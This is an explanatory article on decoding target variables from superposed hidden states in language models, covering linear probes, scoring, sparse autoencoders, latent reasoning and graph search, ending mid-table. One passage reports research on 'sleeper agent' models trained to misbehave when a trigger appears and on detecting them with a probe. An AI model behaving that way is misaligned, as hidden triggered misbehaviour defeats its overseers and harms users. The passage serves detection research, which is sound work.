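# Decoding target variables from superposed hidden states in language models

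## Hidden states, superposition and probes

A large language model turns text into vectors of numbers, changes those vectors layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict what comes next. A hidden state is the vector at one position in the text and one layer. It carries many pieces of information at once, such as the current word, the language of the passage, whether the sentence is a question, and perhaps several possible answers to a problem that the model is partway through. Decoding a target variable means computing one chosen item from that vector, such as a year, a yes-or-no concept, or a node in a graph that the model is searching. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, decode targets to learn what information a model has and, with further experiments, how the model uses it.

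The year is spread over many entries of the vector rather than stored in a single one. Those entries also encode other information, so a decoder has to separate the year from the rest.

### The hidden state as a sum

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token it receives. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then computes two updates and adds both to the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each position separately. The hidden state is therefore a running total, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out:

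$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_j + \text{MLP}_j\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding and $\ell$ is the layer; the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which also has one row per token. It scores each token by taking the inner product of the final state with that token's row, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

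Interpretability work usually adds a second sum, this time over meanings:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,w_i + \xi$$

There are m features. The value of feature i on this input is $f_i$, which might be 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is not. The feature's direction is $w_i$, the vector it adds to the hidden state when active. Typically only a few features, k of them, are active at once. The noise term $\xi$ is the part of the hidden state that the m features don't account for.

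The running total over layers follows from how engineers build transformers, but the sum over features is an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear decoders work for many concepts, and adding a direction to the state often shifts the output in the expected way, which supports the hypothesis. Features that occupy curved surfaces or several interacting dimensions are evidence against it.

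If the hypothesis holds well enough, decoding becomes arithmetic. Pick a readout direction v and take its inner product with the state. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three parts:

$$v\cdot h = \underbrace{(v\cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(v\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{v\cdot\xi}_{\text{noise}}$$

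Interference is the part of the readout that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with v. Suppose the target feature has value $f_1$ and direction (1, 0), and a second feature has value $f_2$ and direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) returns $f_1 + 0.6f_2$, which is off by 0.6 whenever $f_2 = 1$. Reading along (1, −0.75) returns $f_1$ exactly, because the dot product with the second feature's direction is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. So the best readout direction can differ from the feature direction.

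The cancellation makes the readout direction longer. If the noise is equally strong in both coordinates, its variance in the readout rises by 56 per cent (1² + 0.75² = 1.5625). The systematic error that the cancellation removes is called bias, while variance is error that changes with the noise or with the sample used to fit the readout. Choosing between decoding methods is largely a matter of trading bias against variance.

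### Two meanings of superposition

The word "superposition" has two meanings in this literature, and authors rarely stop to say which one they intend.

The older meaning concerns storage. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero nine times in ten, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions overlapped, but since two features seldom fired together, the overlap seldom did harm. High dimensions make this far more attractive: at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, yet the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than the layer has dimensions is feature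 superposition. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in two dimensions:

- The directions are $w_1$ = (1, 0), $w_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $w_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87).
- Feature 1 alone gives h = (1, 0), and the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5.
- Features 1 and 2 together give h = (0.5, 0.87), and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

Replacing negative results with zero recovers feature 1 perfectly when it is the only active feature. When two features are active, the same rule identifies the right pair but halves their values. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and h = (0, 0), which is also the hidden state when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

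The newer meaning concerns search. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied a model that must decide which of two nodes in a graph it can reach from a starting node. They proved that a two-layer transformer can keep every node reached so far in a single vector, as a normalised sum of the nodes' embeddings:

- Nodes A, B, C and D have perpendicular embeddings of length 1, and arrows lead from A to B and from A to C.
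- The state starts as $u_A$ and after one step becomes $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$.
- Its inner products with the four embeddings are then 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.

In candidate superposition, one hidden state holds a weighted sum of several alternative answers or search nodes. The sum is ordinary vector addition, although Zhu and colleagues compare candidate superposition to superposition in quantum mechanics.

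Either kind of superposition can occur without the other. With four dimensions for four nodes, the node embeddings do not overlap, so there is no feature superposition. The three features in the plane do overlap, but they are not mutually exclusive, since a text can be French, polite and a question at once, whereas a search for one destination must end at one node. In a full-sized model the two kinds are likely to occur together, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has dimensions, so a mixture of candidate tokens is a mixture of overlapping vectors.

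### What neurons can and cannot show

Elhage and colleagues proposed feature superposition to explain the earlier observation that many neurons, meaning single entries of a layer's vector, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. However, finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove that the layer uses superposition.

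If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) along the two neuron axes, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a readout along either direction returns its feature without interference. The rotation matters because the running total in a transformer has no operation that singles out its axes, so features there need not line up with neurons. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and they describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that has not yet been established.

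*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a sounder test. A set of features is superposed if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single decoder recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. This excludes the rotated pair, whose directions do not overlap, and any set of features that no single decoder can recover to that accuracy.

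### Probes, scores and principal components

For most targets nobody hands the researcher a direction. A probe supplies one. It is a small model that predicts the target variable from the hidden state, and in its linear form it computes

$$\hat{y} = v\cdot h + b$$

where b is a constant. The researcher collects n hidden states with known answers, lets a fitting procedure choose the v and b that make the prediction error small, and then scores the probe on examples that it has not seen. For a yes-or-no target, a threshold or a softmax turns the number into a verdict. Some probes add nonlinear layers, which lets them find more and makes their success harder to interpret.

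For a numerical target the usual score is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. If the years in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 10 years, then R² = 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. A bad probe can have a negative R² on new data.

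Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, suits yes-or-no targets but depends on the mix of cases. If 95 texts in 100 are harmless, a probe that always answers "harmless" is 95 per cent accurate but detects no harmful texts. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the mix. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If two positives have outputs of 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives have outputs of 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and for these four examples it is 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and 50 per cent at 0.45.

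Principal components are computed from the hidden states alone, without labels. The first is the direction along which the states from many inputs vary most after their average is subtracted. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the variances along three components are 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Keeping the r dominant components means replacing each state with its projection onto those r directions. This discards everything else, including noise and possibly the target, since a year or a concept may not lie where the states vary most. Barez and colleagues name this mismatch as a main weakness of the method.

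Interference between correlated features can carry part of the signal, unlike interference between unrelated features, which is an error to remove. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped reconstruction. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". A purely linear network of this kind does best by computing exactly the projection onto the dominant components.

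### How latent thoughts arise

Many models reason by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. To write each token, the model turns its final hidden state into probabilities over possible tokens, picks one, and uses that token's embedding as its next input. This input does not include the probabilities of the other tokens. Two methods replace the written token with a vector, called a latent thought.

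*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method in which the model's last hidden state, rather than a token, becomes its next input between a start marker and an end marker. Hidden states used this way are called latent thoughts. Training begins with ordinary written reasoning and then, stage by stage, replaces the earliest remaining written step with one or more latent thoughts. The training loss covers only the text that remains after the latent thoughts, so it trains them to help predict that text but doesn't require them to match the steps they replaced. Their content is therefore an open question, which makes them a natural object for decoding.

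*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, drops the unlikely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and feeds back the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.6 for "add", 0.3 for "multiply" and 0.1 for "divide", the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times that of "multiply" plus 0.1 times that of "divide". Zhang and colleagues average embeddings instead of feeding back the final hidden state because models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. In such models, final hidden states and input embeddings belong to different spaces, and using a hidden state as an input causes a mismatch that is hard to fix even with long retraining.

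The same mismatch affects decoding by comparing a state with known embeddings, since the comparison means little if the two are in different spaces. Soft Thinking mixes its candidates by construction, with weights that can be recorded, but researchers have to test whether Coconut's states hold a mixture. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports signs of reasoning with several candidates only in models trained from scratch. Soft Thinking and Coconut both remain standard baselines, and *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses both.

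### Decodable and used

A probe can decode a variable from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that variable to produce its output. Similarly, a postmark shows where a parcel came from, but the sorting office routes the parcel by its address. Changing the address would change where the parcel goes, while smudging the postmark would not. One way to test whether the model uses a variable is to change it in the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

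A target is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden state, and used if changing its representation changes the model's output accordingly. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe will still find it. They describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A direction built from simple question-and-answer pairs, with no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent. A decodable target is enough for an alarm like this, but explaining why the model misbehaved would require a target that the model uses.

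The researcher first chooses a decoder, because more data will not help a linear probe where directions overlap too much for a linear readout. The next step is to obtain a direction, from a known embedding if the target is a token or graph node that has one, and from labelled examples otherwise. The researcher then chooses how many dominant components to keep, which can remove noise or the target itself. A good score still leaves other explanations to rule out. The probe may be detecting something that correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech, or it may be flexible enough to fit almost anything. If neither explains the score, the researcher changes the target's representation inside the running model and checks whether the output changes to match.

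## Deciding whether a linear readout can work

Fitting a probe takes labelled examples, so it helps to know beforehand whether any linear readout could recover the target. That depends mainly on how the feature directions overlap and how many features are active at once.

### Where the error comes from

A readout $v\cdot h$ consists of signal, interference and noise. Subtracting the true value $f_i$ leaves the error:

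$$v\cdot h - f_i = (v\cdot w_i - 1)\,f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v\cdot w_j)\,f_j + v\cdot\xi$$

The first term is zero when $v\cdot w_i = 1$. The interference is zero when $v$ is perpendicular to the direction of every other feature. Neither condition requires $v$ to point the same way as $w_i$ or the feature directions to be perpendicular to one another.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, the readout direction for "cat" is again (1, −0.75), and the one for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Each readout direction is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both readouts return exactly 1 for a text about a happy cat.

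The gap between a feature's direction and its readout direction can be extreme. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1: one vector $c_i$ for each feature, plus two spare vectors a and b. They add a multiple of a to every feature direction and the same multiple of b to every readout direction. With a multiple of 3:

$$w_i = c_i + 3a, \qquad v_i = c_i + 3b$$

The readouts still work because the product $v_i\cdot w_j$ is about 1 when i = j and about 0 otherwise. But any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (their inner product after scaling both to length 1), while a feature's direction and its own readout direction have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Each readout direction is also about 3.2 long, which multiplies the variance from noise by 10. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each readout direction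 must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

With more features (m) than dimensions (d), the conditions for a perfect readout cannot hold for every feature at once. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features with equal variance and no noise, even the best linear readouts leave a total squared error of at least m − d times the variance of one feature. The average R² across features therefore cannot exceed d/m. For three features in two dimensions, this limit is 0.67. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, reading each feature along its own direction achieves only 0.5.

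### Two sparse features in one dimension

This ceiling does not depend on how rarely the features are active. A nonlinear decoder can do much better when they are rare, as Shi and colleagues show with the smallest possible case. Two features share a single dimension with directions 1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The nonlinear decoder uses a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). For p = 0.05, the possible cases are:

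| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so

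$$R^2_{\text{ReLU}} = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ReLU decoder's R² is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 for every p, because half of the variance in h comes from the other feature. The ReLU decoder is therefore better when p is below 1/3, the two are equal at p = 1/3, and the linear decoder is better when the features are more common.

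A low linear R² therefore does not show that a feature is absent from the hidden state, and a linear readout may still be useful. The best linear estimate in the table puts the cases in the right order, but a straight line cannot return 0 for both h = 0 and h = −1 while returning 1 for h = 1. If the researcher only needs a yes-or-no answer, calling feature 1 active whenever h exceeds 0.5 is right 99.75 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for always answering "inactive". The AUROC of h is about 0.98.

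### How wide the layer must be

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the state is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover each feature's value from that sum. Accessibility takes more dimensions, and how many more depends on what counts as success:

| Decoder | Where it must succeed | Width d, up to constants |
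|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with at most k active features | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One fixed linear map | Every input with at most k active features | At least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is enough |
| One fixed linear map, random directions | Any one set of k active features, with high probability | k log m is enough |

Sparse optimisation searches for a short list of active features that add up to the observed state. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the state is (1.2, 1.6). The inner products are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.6, so all three features look active. But the second feature alone, with value 2, gives exactly this state. The first and third together, with values 1.2 and 1.6, also give it. Basis pursuit chooses the explanation with the smallest total of absolute values, which here is the second feature alone, with a total of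 2 rather than 2.8.

Basis pursuit's choice is right if only one feature can be active at a time. If the first and third features were both active, it would give the wrong answer, because two dimensions are too few for this set of directions when k = 2. Classical results in compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that studies such problems, show that in about k log(m/k) dimensions there are sets of directions for which basis pursuit always recovers the right values.

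A fixed linear map cannot adapt to the input in this way. Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough for such a map by choosing directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/k, where ε is the permitted error. If each active feature has a size of at most 1, k of them together add an error of less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once the dimension d is around k² log m/ε².

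Showing that no cleverer linear map avoids the k² is harder, since readout directions can differ from feature directions. The argument goes as follows:

1. List the inner products of all m readout directions with all m feature directions in a square table. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. A table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
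3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that such pairs are numerous, and some single readout must suffer interference from at least 2k features.
4. At least k of those features push the readout in the same direction. An input that activates exactly those k produces an error larger than ε.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes-or-no features, and to readouts that add a constant and apply a ReLU or another increasing function. Such a function never reverses the order of two values, so it can't separate cases that a threshold on the linear readout would confuse. The ReLU's success in one dimension is consistent with this, because R² was an average and the input on which the decoder failed was rare. A guarantee for every input doesn't hold if the decoder fails on even one.

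*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A common hidden-state width, 4,096, lies between the two. These figures set every unknown constant in the formulas to 1, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to whether a particular model has enough dimensions for either method.

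The linear requirement is also much milder if rare failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the feature directions at random. Without noise, reading each feature along its own direction keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

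Doubling the number of active features, k, now doubles the required width instead of roughly quadrupling it. With a million features in total, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can have up to 26 active at once if the error must stay below 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure is acceptable.

The difference between k and k² comes from whether the overlaps cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, with either sign. If the overlaps of 50 active features have random signs, their total interference is typically √50/64 ≈ 0.11. If all 50 have the same sign, it is 50/64 ≈ 0.78. An adversary who could choose from a million features would need only about eight, those with the largest overlaps, to push a readout past 0.5.

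### A worked example with a million features

Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 and stores a million features along random directions of length 1. There is no noise, and every active feature has size 1. A researcher reads each feature along its own direction and calls it active if the result exceeds 0.5. Using the normal approximation that Vompa uses for the sum of the overlaps:

- With k = 50, the interference has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11. The threshold is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so about 3 of the million inactive features produce false alarms. The researcher will almost never miss an active one.
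- With k = 200, the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the threshold is only 2.3 standard deviations away. There are about 12,000 false alarms, and about 2 of the 200 active features go undetected.

Moving the threshold to 0.8 in the second case reduces the false alarms to about 150 but raises the misses to about 36.

A linear readout that produces 12,000 false alarms is useless for finding out everything a state contains. But for one target, the chance of a false alarm is only 1.2 per cent on each input without the target, and the chance of a miss is about the same on each input with it. If the target appears in half of the examples, as in many probing datasets, a linear readout does well even with k = 200.

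The example also shows that R² can be misleading for rare features. If each feature is active with probability 50 in a million, the d/m ceiling limits the average linear R² to 0.004. Yet the same readouts find essentially all the active features with three false alarms. R² is low because the variance of such a rare target is so small that even slight interference exceeds it. In a dataset where the target is active half the time, its variance is 0.25, and the readout's R² is about 1 − 0.012/0.25 = 0.95.

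In Vompa's simulations, the normal approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. The simulations used random directions, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features. A trained model learns its directions instead, and Vompa calls the connection between these results and language models speculative.

### What correlated features change

Features in real text are often correlated, as "December" and "Christmas" are, and interference between correlated features can carry part of the signal. Prieto and colleagues point out that a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly, however many there are, if all the variation in the feature values fits within d directions. The interference is then proportional to the signal. For example, if a feature supplies 30 per cent of its own readout, the features correlated with it supply the other 70 per cent.

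Real text only comes close to this condition, and the variation outside the d directions remains as error. Even so, the d/m ceiling no longer applies, because it assumes independent features, and the worked example's assumption that overlaps have random signs no longer applies either. Counting features is therefore not enough to decide whether a linear readout can work.

The same data can also lead to either kind of code. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and the ReLU removed the interference, as in the one-dimensional example. In their experiments on text, a penalty on large weights favoured the arrangement that uses correlations.

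A readout that relies on correlations can fail when the correlations change. In an example from Vompa, a "Christmas" readout that draws part of its signal from "December" will read too low on a text about Christmas in July. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure with artificial features whose directions they knew. They withheld certain combinations of features from training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The target depended on feature 1 alone, but a probe could score well in training by partly tracking feature 2.

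In one setting, linear probes were 83 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations, while sparse optimisation with learned directions was 92 per cent accurate. With the true directions, sparse optimisation reached about 97 per cent, so the information was still in the state. When the number of features rose to 10,000, the learned features matched the true ones poorly, with an average correlation of about 0.3, and sparse optimisation with learned directions became less accurate than the linear probe.

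### Sparse autoencoders as readouts

Sparse optimisation needs the direction of every feature, which nobody has for a trained language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a substitute set of directions from unlabelled hidden states. Its encoder computes thousands of numbers called latents. In the usual design, it computes each latent by adding a constant to a linear readout and applying a ReLU or similar function, which leaves most latents at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of the learned directions. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one feature.

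An SAE latent is a linear readout with a cutoff, so the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to it too. If a latent beats a fitted probe, the advantage must have another source, and the obvious candidate is the unlabelled data. An SAE trained on a lot of text might find a good direction when a probe has only a few labels to learn from.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. They took hidden states from Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no targets, to them. They compared this with methods that used the hidden state directly, including ordinary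 logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, then measured that method on separate test data. When data was plentiful and balanced, adding SAE probes to the available methods changed the choice on only 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not help on average with scarce examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, the conditions in which the researchers had expected them to be useful.

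They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts, where it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Some other studies have reported gains from SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how the choice of comparison can produce such gains. SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the figure to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that this does not explain every positive result, since studies also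 differ in their latents, classifiers and datasets.

Later work has mostly supported the negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the 113 tasks are now part of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. On eight text-classification datasets with the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report average accuracies of 95.8 per cent for sparse optimisation with learned directions, 95.6 for ordinary linear probes and 94.6 for an SAE. Sparse optimisation beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, but its average lead of 0.2 points over the probe hardly justifies the extra computation. These datasets do not withhold combinations of concepts, so they do not test where sparse optimisation should help most.

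Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that even a model's true features might give a probe little advantage, and they called for tests where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial hidden states from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Every feature had a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis held by construction, but SAEs still made poor probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace SAEs' weakness mainly to their learned directions. When they kept an SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with sparse optimisation, recovery hardly improved. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even SAEs with partly random, untrained weights come close to trained ones on some probing tests.

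A more powerful encoder does not necessarily fix this. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the direction that best fits the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process with the remainder. When Vompa replaced the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, with SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.04 with matching pursuit and 0.10 with an ordinary SAE. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs can improve their reconstructions without learning the true features, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a target can be decoded.

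SAEs retain one practical advantage in that their latents often come with descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent that responded to ungrammatical text to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Logistic regression also found the problem, but only after the latent had indicated where to look.

### Choosing a decoder

The choice depends on what the researcher already knows. The widths below assume random directions, active features of size 1 and no noise, so they are rough guides.

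- For one named target with labelled examples, start with a linear probe on the hidden state. Judge it by AUROC, or by its errors at a suitable threshold, as well as by R². Keeping false alarms and misses to 1 per cent each takes about 22 dimensions per active feature, which allows about 190 active features when d = 4,096.
- For a long list of candidates with known directions, such as tokens or graph nodes, use a linear readout with a threshold if few are active. Scanning a million candidates with only one expected false alarm takes about 90 dimensions per active feature, or at most 45 active features when d = 4,096. With more than that, use sparse optimisation.
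- With neither labels nor known directions, use an SAE to suggest targets, then label some examples and check each suggestion with an ordinary probe.

A poor score from a linear probe is not enough to conclude that the target is absent, because a nonlinear probe may still recover it. But a nonlinear probe sometimes scores higher only because the linear one was badly fitted. If the readout has to work on unfamiliar combinations of features, keeping some combinations out of the training data and testing on those will help show whether it does.

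## Reading a target node by comparing a state with candidate embeddings

When the target is a token or a graph node, the model's own weights supply a direction for every candidate. The simplest decoder takes the inner product of the hidden state with each candidate's embedding $u_i$ and picks the candidate with the largest result:

$$s_i = u_i\cdot h, \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_i\, s_i$$

Comparing a state with candidate embeddings needs no labelled examples and works on a single state. It fails when the embeddings overlap or come from a different space than the state. Graph search is a good task for studying this method because Zhu and colleagues worked out exactly what the state should contain.

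### A model that searches a graph

In the reachability task, the prompt lists each of the graph's one-way edges as a source node, a target node and a marker that ends the edge. A question marker then introduces the two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable, and a reasoning marker introduces the root, where the search starts. After the latent thoughts, an answer marker prompts the model for the result.

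Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, B→D and E→F, the root is A, and the candidates are D and F. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that the thought after c steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within c steps of the root and $|V_c|$ is their number. The first thought is $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$, as in the earlier example. The model computes the second as follows:

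1. In the first layer, attention copies each edge's source and target into two separate blocks of the hidden state at that edge's marker.
2. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the source stored at each marker. It gives equal weight to A→B, A→C and B→D, whose sources are in the thought, and almost none to E→F.
3. Attention adds the targets of those edges to the thought. The weights are now 0.58 for A, 0.77 for B and C, and 0.19 for D, plus small traces of other tokens.
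4. The MLP takes the inner product of this vector with every token's embedding. It replaces results below a threshold (1/24 for six nodes) with 0 and the rest with 1, then adds up the embeddings with those weights. After rescaling to length 1, A, B, C and D each have a weight of 0.5.

The MLP is thus an inner-product readout with a cutoff, which the model applies to its own state at every step.

At the answer marker, the first layer copies in the last thought and the second layer adds the two candidates. The sum contains D twice because D is both a reachable node and a candidate. After rescaling, the sum's inner product is 2/3 with the embedding of D and 1/3 with each of the embeddings of A, B, C and F, so the model outputs D.

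Zhu and colleagues proved that one set of weights gives the right answer for every graph up to a chosen size, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known result for written reasoning with a fixed-depth transformer needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes, though nobody has proved that written reasoning requires that many.

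The proof assumes that all token embeddings are perpendicular, which is impossible in a language model with more tokens than dimensions.

### Signal and noise

Now suppose the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the state is an equal sum of K nodes divided by √K. The inner product with one of those nodes is

$$u_i\cdot h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{j\neq i} u_i\cdot u_j$$

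The first term is the signal. The overlaps in the second term have random signs, so they add up to about √(K/d), as for the random feature directions earlier. Dividing by √K leaves noise of about 1/√d, however many nodes the state contains. A node that is absent from the state has the same noise and no signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1/\sqrt{K}}{1/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

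With d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the noise is 0.036. The signal is 0.33 for K = 9 and 0.10 for K = 100, so the signal-to-noise ratios are 9.2 and 2.8.

A ratio of 2.8 is usually enough to tell which of two known candidates the state contains, but a search of the whole vocabulary will often pick a token that isn't there. With 100 nodes in the state, the signal is 0.10. If one of two candidates is present, the difference between their inner products has a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.036 = 0.051, so the absent candidate has the larger inner product about 1 time in 40. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest inner product among the absent tokens is typically about 0.15, well above the signal. Both methods work when the state contains only nine nodes.

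The calculation assumes equal weights. A node with weight λ in a state of length 1 has a signal of λ, but the noise stays the same, so a node with a weight of 0.03 is hard to detect even when the state contains few other nodes.

### When embeddings overlap

Related tokens often have embeddings that overlap much more than random ones. Let two embeddings of length 1 have cosine similarity ρ, and let the state be $a_1u_1 + a_2u_2$ plus noise with variance σ² in every direction. Ignoring the noise, the inner products are

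$$s_1 = a_1 + \rho\,a_2, \qquad s_2 = \rho\,a_1 + a_2$$

With ρ = 0.6, a state that holds only node 1 with weight 1 gives a false reading of 0.6 for node 2. Solving the two equations together removes this bias, just as a corrected readout direction did for two overlapping features:

$$\hat a_2 = \frac{s_2 - \rho\,s_1}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{0.6 - 0.6\times 1}{0.64} = 0$$

The noise variance again rises, here from σ² to σ²/(1 − ρ²). The joint estimate of node 2's weight has the smaller mean squared error when node 1's weight is above σ/√(1 − ρ²):

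| Cosine similarity | False reading for node 2 | Noise variance of joint estimate | Joint estimate is better when node 1's weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
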